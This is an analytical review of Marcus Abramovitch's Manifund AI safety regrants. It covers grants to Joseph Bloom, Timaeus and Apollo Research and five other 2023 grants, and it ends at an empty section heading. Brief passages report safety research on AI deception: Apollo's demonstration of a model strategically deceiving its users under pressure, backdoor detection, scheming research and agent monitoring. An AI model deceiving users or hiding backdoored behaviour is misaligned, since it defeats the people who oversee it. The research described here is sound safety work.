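# Marcus Abramovitch's grants as a Manifund AI safety regrantor

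## How Manifund regranting works, and what Abramovitch set out to fund

Marcus Abramovitch is a cryptocurrency trader and former professional poker player who has directed grants on Manifund since July 2023. Manifund is a US charity whose website lets donors fund projects in public, either directly or by delegating money to regrantors, such as Abramovitch, who grant it at their own discretion. By late November 2026 he had made 16 of these grants, called regrants, worth $198,059 in total. Most were for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

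Manifund developed around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Abramovitch is part of the movement, and since April 2026 he has also led Manifund's animal welfare fund, the Falcon Fund.

### From donor to grantee

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the crypto exchange FTX, pioneered regranting in 2022 and gave away about $100 million in six months. FTX then collapsed, and grant decisions across effective altruism slowed. Manifund launched a much smaller regranting program in 2023, with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000.

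A donor gives money to Manifund and either divides it among regrantors or lets the charity do so. A regrantor then picks a person or organisation to fund, usually after a conversation, and writes an explanation. People who need money can also post a proposal on the site, which a regrantor or an ordinary donor may choose to fund. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, then release the money to the recipient's account on the site, where the recipient can withdraw it. In its rules, Manifund keeps the right to veto any grant but promises to defer strongly to regrantors. Regrantors can fund their own projects, which staff examine more closely, but they cannot withdraw their budgets.

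The route is especially useful to individuals. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that generally pay out only to registered charities, so an independent researcher would have to find a charity willing to act as sponsor to receive this money. Manifund is a charity, and its *Why self-fund your regranting?* (2026) lists this sponsorship, grant agreements and bank transfers among the tasks Manifund takes over.

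Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, and the regrantor's written rationale for the grant. The usual rationale form has headings for the main points in favour, the regrantor's reservations, how the regrantor chose the amount, and conflicts of interest. Abramovitch filled it in for most of his 2023 grants and wrote looser comments for most of the later ones.

Other large funders of AI safety mostly wait for applications, whereas a Manifund regrantor can also approach people who have not applied. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the best known of these funders, several people score each proposal and the fund decides by the average. Manifund argued in 2025 that a single decision-maker does better with speculative ideas. Averaging can lead a fund to reject a proposal that one person loves and the others find odd, but a regrantor can back it alone and take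 the blame if it fails. Manifund calls this hits-based giving, in which many grants may achieve little as long as a few do very well. Manifund has also paid recipients within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* makes the bolder claim that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because anyone with a specialism knows of a few good opportunities that a foundation has missed, and funds those first. But Manifund was raising money when it made the claim, and the evidence it offered was a list of its own best grants, with no comparison to a committee's record.

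Some people doubted the solo approach from the start. Ozzie Gooen, who had sat on the Long-Term Future Fund, commented on the 2023 announcement that they made their best grants in a team and had rather liked averaging votes. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that teamwork has its own drawbacks and that speed should probably take priority for grants under about $20,000. Solo budgets also led to a problem that Manifund's staff called "funding chicken", in which several regrantors like a project but each waits for another to fund it.

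In its review of 2023, the first year of regranting, Manifund reported that five prominent regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 had mostly been too busy to look for grants and had given out much of their money in the last weeks of the year. It was happier with a second group of 11, which included Abramovitch. They had about $50,000 each, and many had no record of grantmaking. Their budgets came from Manifund's own funds, chiefly a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety.

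By July 2026 the programme had paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, through 22 regrantors, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Abramovitch's share is a little under 4 percent.

Jesse Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, favoured young projects that need money quickly, that big funders may overlook, and about which the regrantor has knowledge others lack. Chen added the warning signs: a grant of $100,000 or more, to an established and well-funded organisation, from a single very busy regrantor. Abramovitch has never granted more than $25,000 at a time, so the main question about their grants is whether the recipients would have found the money elsewhere.

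### Abramovitch's background and criteria

Abramovitch was a professional poker player and a chemistry doctoral student, and became a managing partner of AltX, a cryptocurrency hedge fund. They practise earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. In 2026, Manifund put Abramovitch's personal donations at about $1.5 million, more than 60 percent of their lifetime earnings, with most of it going to animal welfare. The regrants are separate from these donations because they used other people's money.

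On their Manifund profile, Abramovitch describes AI as the greatest current existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. They worry more than most effective altruists about engineered pandemics and about animals. They particularly fear "lock-in", a future in which present attitudes to animals become permanent and their suffering continues indefinitely.

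Abramovitch also says in the profile that, when choosing grants, they would rather bet on very smart people who share the funder's values and have the right incentives than on a good starting idea. They consider themselves a very good judge of people. They think direct work solves problems sooner than long reflection does, because the work turns up new information. They also think effective altruists exaggerate the ways a grant might do harm, and so take too few risks.

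Abramovitch would rather fund work on detecting deception in AI systems than someone's training in safety research, the promotion of AI governance, or a "meta" organisation, which supports other people's work instead of doing its own. They would also rather fund a group building refuges on islands than a person who wants to spend a year doing research on a laptop. The concern with incentives is vaguer on the profile, but it shows in a comment to an applicant who wanted to move into British technology policy, in which Abramovitch suggested a six-month loan as a much better form of funding than a grant.

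Abramovitch acknowledges that, under these criteria, they are willing to fund a capable person from their own network who shares their values, even when Abramovitch knows too little to judge the research or its progress. They also wrote in two of the 2023 rationales that they could not judge the science.

This approach is defensible, since few people can assess a new line of AI research and Manifund itself advises regrantors to "fund people, not projects." But it makes the grants depend heavily on Abramovitch's judgment of character and on the opinions of experts they trust. Capable people who interview badly, or whom nobody in the network knows, are less likely to be funded. Outsiders also cannot tell from a profile whether the regrantor judges people well, and can only look at what the recipients went on to do.

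Abramovitch did not follow the stated preferences very strictly either. Their largest grant went to an independent researcher, Joseph Bloom, and another early grant paid for forecasts about AI governance. Several later grants went to films, videos and journalism.

### The 16 grants and the balance

The ledger on Abramovitch's profile shows how long ago each payment was made but not the exact date. The months for 2023 therefore come from Manifund's posts and the order of the ledger entries, and some are approximate.

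| Date | Recipient or project | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Jul 2023 | Joseph Bloom, independent AI safety research | $25,000 |
| Jul or Aug 2023 | Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, steering AI models with brain data | $15,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Jesse Hoogland's team, later Timaeus, on how structure forms in neural networks | $10,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Forecasts on AI governance policies | $9,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Apollo Research, tests for deception in AI systems | $9,999 |
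| Late 2023 | Research on the internal features of language models | $8,500 |
| Late 2023 | New research directions in AI alignment | $4,800 |
| Late 2023 | Experiments on the branding of effective altruism and longtermism | $16,650 |
| | **Total for 2023** | **$98,949** |
| May 2025 | *Making God*, a documentary on AI risks | $5,000 |
| Aug 2025 | Videos on free speech in the UK | $7,500 |
| Sep 2025 | Research on AI scams aimed at older people | $10,000 |
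| Sep–Nov 2025 | Measuring the cost-effectiveness of AI safety content | $5,000 |
| Nov 2025 | CaML, aligning advanced AI with the interests of nonhumans | $20,000 |
| Dec 2025 | Isolating knowledge of weapons of mass destruction in language models | $24,110 |
| Dec 2025 | Progress Studies YouTube Channel | $20,000 |
| Jun 2026 | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $7,500 |
| | **Total for 2025 and 2026** | **$99,110** |
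| | **Total** | **$198,059** |

Abramovitch made eight grants before 2024 and eight after it, averaging about $12,400 in each period. The initial budget was $50,000. Manifund's August 2023 newsletter, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, announced another $50,000 in recognition of the "excellent regrants" already started. The programme was about a month old, so the praise must have been for how promising the grants looked. The ledger shows no new deposit in 2024, and no grants date from that year. Abramovitch was not among the first ten regrantors Manifund named for 2025, but received $100,000 that spring.

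The ledger also lists $1,069 that Abramovitch spent on impact certificates in three projects, one of them a trading assistant bot by a high school student. Impact certificates are shares in a charitable project that pay out if the project later wins a prize for what it achieved.

Abramovitch's account received $232,679: $225,000 from Manifund, $7,600 from other users towards the budget, and $79 in small credits, including $29 from a certificate trade. Grants, certificates and $1,051 returned to Manifund in 2024 account for $200,179 of this. The remaining $32,500 matches the balance on the profile in late November 2026. The $1,051 equals the amount left from the 2023 budget of $100,000 after that year's grants.

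The remaining $32,500 equals the two sums that reached the account in 2026, a $25,000 deposit around May and a $7,500 donation around September. Abramovitch has in effect used up everything they received before 2026 and, as of that date, none of the later money.

### The limit on the 2023 money

Abramovitch had given most of their own donations to animal causes, and in 2023 tried to bring one animal charity, the Shrimp Welfare Project, to donors' attention. The charity wanted money for electrical stunners, at $60,000 each, so that farmed shrimp would be unconscious at slaughter. It had agreements with two producers and estimated that it would help more than 4,000 shrimp a year per dollar spent.

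Abramovitch called this extremely cost-effective. They put a shrimp's welfare range, roughly the span between the best and worst it can feel, at about 3 percent of a human's. They thought the enormous number of farmed shrimp outweighed the chance that shrimp feel nothing. They also complained that too much money went to founding new charities and too little to expanding proven ones.

Yet Abramovitch proposed a grant of only $1, reasoning that the donors had intended the money for "longtermist" purposes and that it would be wrong to spend it on anything else. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and its adherents usually focus on preventing catastrophes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The dollar would put the project "on the board", where other people could see it, and Abramovitch said they would donate to it later.

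Manifund's rules did not strictly require this restraint. The charity had called the 2023 round "Longtermist Regrants" and picked regrantors who prioritized global catastrophic risks, but it also told them they could fund projects in any cause area. Abramovitch took the stricter reading, against their own preferences. Abramovitch may never have sent the $1. Their ledger does not show the payment, and the Manifund account of the shrimp charity's chief executive, Andres Jimenez Zorrilla, lists only a $100 deposit.

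## Three early grants that Manifund counts as successes: Joseph Bloom, Timaeus and Apollo Research

When Manifund raised money for its 2026 programme, it named six regrants as its best, and Abramovitch had contributed to three of them. Manifund chose the six in hindsight, after asking the AI system Claude to rank every regrant Manifund had made, so the list doesn't show how the average grant turned out. Abramovitch gave the three projects $44,999 in the summer of 2023, a little under half of the money Abramovitch granted that year.

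### Joseph Bloom

Bloom had trained in computational biology and had been doing independent research for about six months when he asked for money on Manifund. He worked on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. He studied decision transformers, which are networks that learn to act from recorded behaviour. Bloom treated them as simple stand-ins for language models, and hoped that learning how they represent goals would help people detect AI systems with the wrong goals.

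Abramovitch relied heavily on other people's opinions of Bloom. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had made him the top choice in the Nonlinear Network, a scheme in which experts rate AI safety projects for donors. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens, which Abramovitch called the top software package in the field. Abramovitch's one reservation was that Bloom seemed young and might find better mentors in an established team. That option was limited, because Google DeepMind had recently interviewed Bloom and decided not to hire him.

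Abramovitch thought the project deserved at least $110,000. They gave $25,000, half of their budget at the time, and another large donor also gave $25,000. Small gifts brought the total to $51,400.

Bloom first worked with Jay Bailey, a former software engineer, on a small network trained to play a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. Several attempts to trace the network's algorithms failed, but by October 2023 they had found its internal representation of the goal and could manipulate it. Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how the language model GPT-J can spell words, although it does not receive them letter by letter. They found the information about letters and could delete it, but the model then tended to predict later letters from the same word. Bloom concluded that researchers can find a concept inside a model without being able to predict what changing it will do.

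In a progress update on his Manifund page, Joseph Bloom wrote that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. The work had gone more slowly than he expected, and it was based on the assumption that language models would be harder to interpret directly than they turned out to be.

By then Bloom had changed direction. Other researchers were getting good results from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Bloom compared their importance for neural networks to that of DNA sequencing for cell biology. He asked Abramovitch and the other main donor whether he could switch, and both agreed. Abramovitch had written months earlier that Bloom had earned the right to choose his own direction.

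Abramovitch rated the grant "10/10" in late 2023 and promised to find more money if Bloom needed it. Judging by the order of the comments, this was shortly before Bloom published his own, much less positive assessment. Abramovitch was going by Bloom's monthly reports, good feedback from others and probably the promise of the new direction, and is very unlikely to have based the score on the gridworld results.

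The switch went well. Bloom joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Nanda as his mentor, and this also resolved Abramovitch's reservation. In early 2024 he released a set of sparse autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, along with his training code, which became the open-source library SAELens. He later co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for AI safety research. MATS's page *Joseph Bloom* now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, where his team looks for ways to tell whether a model is hiding something.

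Manifund also credits the grant with Bloom's part in Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind. That credit is generous, because Gemma Scope came out in mid-2024 and Bloom already had another six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, to follow Manifund's.

Researchers have since become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and gave them a lower priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that Bloom co-wrote, treats the information lost by the method as an unsolved problem. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders to explore what a model has learned. In 2026 Manifund said that the tools from Bloom's collaboration with Neuronpedia,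 a website for examining the features that sparse autoencoders find, were widely used.

Abramovitch has a better claim to credit for Bloom than for Timaeus or Apollo, having supplied almost half of the money, early, to someone working alone. But Nanda had said that many people wanted to hire Bloom, and Lightspeed funded him within months. Without Abramovitch, Bloom might have done the same work somewhat later.

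### Timaeus

Timaeus began when Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and the mathematician Daniel Murfet requested six months of research funding. They wanted to test developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that much of this structure forms in phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes in how the network computes. They planned to look for these transitions using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. If the idea worked, researchers might be able to detect a dangerous ability as it formed.

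Abramovitch liked the low cost of the researchers, Hoogland's clear explanations and the chance to bring Murfet into AI safety. Abramovitch reasoned that if the theory held up, a great deal of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply to neural networks. But they were "not equipped to judge" whether it would, and thought the team had not worked out what to do next if it succeeded. Abramovitch also disclosed that they might hire van Wingerden as a consultant for their own business. This conflict looks minor because, as Abramovitch pointed out, paying van Wingerden to do something else probably went against Abramovitch's own interests.

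Abramovitch gave $10,000 of the roughly $143,000 the project received, or 7 percent. He wanted to get it past a $125,000 threshold while saving money for two other grants. The other three regrantors gave about $133,000, so the project would have passed the threshold without his grant. The largest sum came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had mentored Hoogland and knew the work far better than Abramovitch did.

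The team launched Timaeus in October 2023 and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn. Abramovitch, who had heard it was $500,000, decided to give no more for the time being. In 2025 Timaeus received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety. In June 2026 Timaeus announced a merger with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a non-profit, Resolution. Within weeks Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160m commitment* (2026).

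The research partly confirmed the original idea. The team's main tool, the local learning coefficient, gauges how complex a network's solution is by measuring how much its internal settings must be disturbed before its behaviour changes meaningfully. Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reported that phase transitions were real in simple models and that the tool could detect them. Larger models changed less sharply but still went through distinct stages. In some of these, the coefficient moved a lot while the usual measure of training progress barely changed. Richardson, reviewing the grant in 2025, thought the key insight about phase transitions had been validated, which is a little strong given the results for larger models.

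Practical uses have come more slowly. Timaeus asked for $670,000 in 2024 to apply the tool to four safety problems, and received $80,680. When Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, he reported that the team had not built its planned detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Other researchers had since succeeded with a closely related method. The team had skipped a second project and left the main work of a third unpublished, although several of the ideas went into later papers.

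Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, informally advised Timaeus. In 2024 he praised the team but was wary of the theory, having seen other elegant mathematical accounts of neural networks explain rather little in practice. Resolution acknowledged in its launch post that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works in the most advanced systems.

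### The 53-fold estimate

Manifund (2026) asked what the first donors to Timaeus would have earned if it had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and compared this with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, a ratio of about 53. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost. Abramovitch's $10,000 would have become about $534,000.

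The result depends heavily on how much of the grant one counts and how much of it one credits to Timaeus:

| Share credited to Timaeus | Full $160m | $108m base only |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 133-fold | 90-fold |
| 20% (Manifund's choice) | 53-fold | 36-fold |
| 5% | 13-fold | 9-fold |

Manifund's 20 percent is cautious by headcount, since four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. But Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. If Coefficient Giving was mainly backing Irving and the plan for a large new organisation, 5 percent may be more accurate. Even at 20 percent, the regrantors' stake is just under $5.2 million with the base grant alone, so the claim that this one grant more than repaid the whole programme depends on some of the conditional money. At 5 percent, the stake is worth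 less than $2 million.

The estimate also ignores dilution. Manifund assumed that donors buy the same fraction of the organisation each year, but in a real start-up, later investments would shrink the first investors' stake. If each year's donors bought 20 percent, the 2023 stake would have shrunk to about half its size after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the return would be 27-fold.

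A more basic problem is that the calculation counts later funding as impact. A start-up's price reflects the profits investors expect from it, but a grant is money a donor spends in the hope of doing some good. Resolution has only one funder so far and describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail, in which case the calculation would still give a 53-fold return.

Timaeus might have found money without the regrants. In its 2023 proposal on Manifund, the team wrote that it had already sent similar, somewhat broader applications to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid within months. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received this later funding regardless, and that the regrants allowed the organization to start several months sooner. Hoogland agreed that they had saved months, but was also "pretty sure" that the public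 support from Manifund's regrantors helped to secure the later grants. A head start of several months may well have been worth $143,000, but it earns the regrants much less credit than a share in everything Timaeus went on to do.

### Apollo Research

Of the three, Apollo Research needed Abramovitch's money least. The organisation, which tests AI systems for deception, launched in London in May 2023 with eight people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $500,000. This funding would pay the existing team for about a year. Apollo wanted Manifund's money to hire three more people and expand both its tests of model behaviour and its interpretability research.

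Abramovitch admired Apollo's team and considered deception in AI systems a tractable and "most important" problem. Abramovitch thought Apollo might productively spend more than $20 million a year within four years, preferred that it become a non-profit rather than a company selling audits, and believed funding in the first few years would be pivotal for this.

One of their reservations was the cost per person. In the comments on Manifund's *Apollo Research*, the organisation replied that it budgeted $200,000 a year for each employee, including computing and office costs, and that this was less than other AI safety labs spent. Abramovitch also could not understand why the large funders did not cover everything. Apollo said that several funders had each expected someone else to fill the gap.

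Abramovitch gave Apollo Research $9,999. Other regrantors gave far more, including single payments of $200,000 and $100,000, and Manifund puts the total at $335,000. By Apollo's estimate of its costs, his grant paid for about two and a half weeks of one employee's time.

They also predicted that in a year and a half to two years Apollo would have outperformed most grants per dollar, although they admitted that this would be very hard to measure. Apollo had done a lot by the time that period ended, between early and mid-2025. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users. Its interpretability team published three papers in the first year, according to its anniversary review (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo then began testing unreleased models for leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic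 included its findings in their safety reports on o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Abramovitch was probably right, then, though the standard was low. Most grants in a hits-based programme achieve little, and few recipients gain access to unreleased models. It is much less clear whether Apollo also did better per dollar than a cheap project such as Bloom's, because Apollo spent far more.

Apollo Research's work has since changed. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described teams for research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals), for monitoring and for governance, but no interpretability team. Apollo now sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

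On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, rather than the non-profit Abramovitch had wanted. It also announced that it had raised money from investors. It said it was making the change because demand for its work was growing, and argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Apollo was already charging for evaluations. It said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

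The company has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission first, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. These directors would be a minority in either case. Apollo received the donations that Abramovitch considered pivotal and still became a company, although it had said publicly since 2023 that it might. The donors did pay for more than two years of its work as a non-profit.

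Manifund calls this grant "less exciting" than some others on its list because it followed $2 million from larger funders. Manifund still suggests a tenfold return, based on its guess that investors put in about $20 million. Apollo has real shares, but its donors received none. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at an outside firm's valuation, and the non-profit plans to spend its remaining funds on the same mission.

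### Sharing the credit

Abramovitch provided 49 percent of Bloom's Manifund money, 7 percent of Timaeus's and 3 percent of Apollo's. Including Apollo's larger funders reduces his share of its funding to about 0.4 percent. Dividing credit in these proportions at least prevents several donors from each claiming the whole success.

The success of these grants does not show what difference any one donor made. If Abramovitch had kept the $10,000, Timaeus would have started with $133,000 and perhaps bought less computing time. Apollo would hardly have noticed the difference. Yet if every regrantor reasoned this way, none would give. Austin Chen remembered a bit of this "funding chicken" over both organisations in 2023. A donor who helps end such a standoff deserves some credit, even if someone else's money would have done just as well.

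What each regrantor knew also matters. Hubinger had worked with Hoogland, so a grant from Hubinger could give other donors new information about Timaeus. Abramovitch had no such inside knowledge of Timaeus, and Apollo's quality was already known by August 2023. Much of the insight about Bloom came from Nanda, but Abramovitch acted on it by committing half of their budget.

Commenters on Manifund's 53-fold post proposed that when a large funder backs a project, it should repay the small donor who funded it earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar with its speculation grants. Repayment would remove the reason to wait and let the small donor use the money again. But it would also reward people for guessing what Coefficient Giving will fund, even when Coefficient would have found the project without them.

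## The other five grants of 2023

The remaining $53,950 that Abramovitch granted in 2023 went to five less celebrated projects, at least two of which led to published research.

### Brain scans and language models

Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple wanted to find out whether a scan of someone's brain could steer a language model. Thiergart had co-written the original paper on activation steering, a technique for changing what a model writes by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity. Other researchers had found that a simple linear mapping can translate between the internal representations of two models. Thiergart and Dalrymple suggested in their Manifund proposal that an equally simple mapping might connect some aspects of a person's brain state to a language model's representations.

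They planned to scan about 25 volunteers for an hour each using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They would then look for a mapping between the scans and the model's activity. If they found one, researchers might be able to steer a model towards a particular person's attitudes. Researchers might also be able to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to reproduce humanlike brain states when scoring answers. Thiergart and Dalrymple hoped these reward models would work better in unfamiliar situations. They admitted that the work would be a waste of time if AI systems don't make value judgments the way humans do.

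The budget was $244,000, including $158,000 for salaries and related taxes and only $16,500 for scanner time. The project raised $30,150, about 12 percent of its budget, including $15,000 from Abramovitch.

Abramovitch felt unqualified to judge the experiment and called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". Thiergart had explained the idea clearly in an interview and wanted to manage projects, a skill Abramovitch thought was scarce in AI safety. Reviewers in the Nonlinear Network had also praised two of Thiergart's proposals, and Abramovitch funded the one that excited Thiergart more. Abramovitch worried about the cost and that Thiergart, who had another job, might not work on the project full-time. Abramovitch expected the $15,000 to get the project started while Thiergart discussed a cheaper version with the Foresight Institute, another funder.

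When Abramovitch asked for an update in early 2024, work had not begun. The project had not raised the minimum it needed, and the money was still in Thiergart's account. Thiergart expected to decide with Dalrymple by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the funds.

It is unclear what they decided. In April 2025 Thiergart's Manifund ledger listed the donations but no withdrawal or refund, and by late November 2026 none of the money had come back to Abramovitch's account. Thiergart may have used the money for something else without announcing it.

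Abramovitch could have avoided this by promising the $15,000 only if Thiergart raised enough for the smaller version. Paying up front can attract more funding, but here it left about 15 percent of Abramovitch's grants for the year unused for months at least.

Work on the general idea continued after the project ended. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) describes an attempt to steer language models along directions derived from magnetic recordings of brain activity, using an existing dataset of 12 people listening to stories. Using existing recordings would have saved Thiergart the scanner costs, which were only about 7 percent of the budget.

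According to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, as research manager in summer 2023. In February 2024 Thiergart founded MIRI's technical governance team, which works on AI regulation, security and ways to verify international agreements. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, a company they founded to help AI developers protect their systems against the most capable state attackers. Thiergart also became a Manifund regrantor in 2025. In *lisathiergart's Shortform* (lisathiergart, 2025), they offered up to $100,000 for work on AI security and technical governance.

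All this supports Abramovitch's opinion of Thiergart, but it is weak evidence that the grant helped. Thiergart joined MIRI the same summer as the grant and built a career there on work unrelated to brain scans. A grant can help a person even when the project fails, by giving them time to learn or introducing them to useful people, and Manifund does count Thiergart among the former grantees who became regrantors. But Thiergart's grant went unspent, so any benefit must have come from the contacts and the public endorsement, whereas Bloom's grant paid for months of research.

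### Two independent researchers

Abramovitch's $8,500 grant to Kunvar Thaman was also a bet on a person, but this time Abramovitch already knew him. Thaman asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, a project to study how the features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model combine to produce its behaviour. He proposed switching off a feature in one layer and watching which features changed in a later layer. He hoped that grouping similar features would let him trace the circuits that connect them in larger models than existing methods could handle. He also wanted to know whether a model trained on part of a dataset learns a subset of the features it would learn from all of it.

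Abramovitch knew from many conversations that Thaman was very smart, doubted that other people would notice, and therefore felt "pretty uniquely able" to make the grant. They also thought that, if the grant succeeded, it would buy about ten times as much interpretability research per dollar as most projects they saw. The $8,500 covered computing and a very low minimum salary. Abramovitch was concerned that independent researchers without mentors do not have a great record, but expected the grant to help Thaman get into MATS or a similar programme.

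On paper, this is one of Abramovitch's best-justified grants. Thaman had been paying for the work himself, no other donor contributed, and Abramovitch knew something that other funders did not. It is also one of the hardest for an outsider to check, because the main evidence was Abramovitch's private impression. Abramovitch declared no conflict of interest. Manifund's form lists romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships as examples of conflicts, but not friendship.

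By December 2025 Thaman had posted no results on the project's page, and Manifund still listed the grant as active, so readers can't tell from Manifund's public record whether Abramovitch was right about Thaman. The lack of posted results isn't evidence that the work failed, since researchers often publish elsewhere without telling a small donor.

Lawrence Chan was much better known. He had been an AI safety grantmaker and had just left the organisation now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In his Manifund proposal, *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, he complained that most researchers were crowding into a few areas, chiefly mechanistic interpretability and attempts to make language models misbehave. He asked for $30,000 to spend the equivalent of three months looking for neglected areas. He planned to start with adversarial training,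 in which developers train a model on examples chosen to make it fail.

Evan Hubinger endorsed the project and said he would have funded all of it if he hadn't been running out of money. Neel Nanda also recommended it. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, declined to look into it for now because it resembled projects that others would fund without him. Manifund's ledger shows donations of $25,000 and $200, followed by Abramovitch's $4,800, which brought the total to $30,000. Abramovitch liked Chan's reasoning and had met him briefly, but relied mainly on the endorsements. He noted that Nanda's advice had worked out very well with Bloom.

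The last $4,800 probably made little difference to the research. Chan was already working on it at his own expense, hoping donors would pay him back if it went well, so he was unlikely to stop once he had $25,200.

Chan had written that he would consider the effort a failure without at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a small experiment with preliminary results. He soon dropped adversarial training because other researchers had taken up many of the same ideas. He turned to the theory of mechanistic interpretability. He had set out to avoid that crowded field, but he thought its theoretical questions were still neglected. His final report describes two papers.

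In one paper, Chan and his collaborators looked for a way to tell whether researchers understand a network. A person can prove how accurate a very small model is by checking every possible input, but someone who understands how it works should be able to write a shorter proof. The team tested this idea on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that pick the largest number from a list. They proved meaningful statements about the models' behaviour and found that they could use a proof's length and quality to measure understanding. Chan does not expect formal proofs to work for the most advanced models.

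The other paper is about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Earlier models of superposition mostly described how a single layer stores features. Chan's group built a model in which a network also computes with these overlapping features, over many layers. The work also changed Chan's mind about the common picture behind it, in which a network approximates a circuit of simple yes-or-no features. He came to think interesting computation needs features that suppress one another, which that picture leaves out.

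Chan mentions no literature reviews in his final report, so the project may technically have failed his original test. Two papers still look like a good return on $30,000, with computing donated by two other organisations. Abramovitch supplied 16 percent of the money.

### Forecasting an AI treaty

In Manifund's *Forecasting treaty on artificial intelligence safety and cooperation TAISC*, Tolga Bilge asked for $9,000 to improve a draft treaty on AI and a set of conditional forecasts. The treaty would ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of AI chips and promote cooperation on safety. Bilge belonged to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, which had forecast how the treaty would affect the risk from AI. The group had done the same for the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that an open letter had called for in 2023.

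Abramovitch paid all of it, despite thinking that forecasting received about ten times too much money. They mostly objected to funding forecasting platforms blindly, and thought that predicting a policy's effects was one of the best uses of forecasters. They knew of nobody else trying to measure the effects of AI policies, thought the price was very low, and hoped Bilge would do much more of this work after graduating. But they also worried that the forecasters might be "just guessing" and that the numbers would make the guesses seem more reliable than they were.

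That worry is hard to settle for this kind of forecast. A prediction of what would happen under a treaty can be scored only if governments adopt the treaty, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A good overall track record is some reason to trust the forecasters, but it comes mostly from questions that had clear answers.

Less than half of the money was for forecasting. The budget set aside $4,000 for forecasters (half of it for work they had already done), $3,000 for a website and $2,000 for work on the treaty. The grant was therefore partly for promoting AI governance, which Abramovitch ranks below direct technical work in his profile.

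Austin Chen approved the grant. Bilge also planned an open letter calling for a treaty, which Chen expected to have almost no effect without support from others in AI governance. Bilge agreed and said he was already seeking that support. According to the proposal, an early push might produce a weak treaty that made a strong one harder to get. Bilge has not reported back on the Manifund page, but the plan was to publish and campaign elsewhere, so the lack of an update there is a poor guide to what the $9,000 achieved.

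### Testing the language of effective altruism

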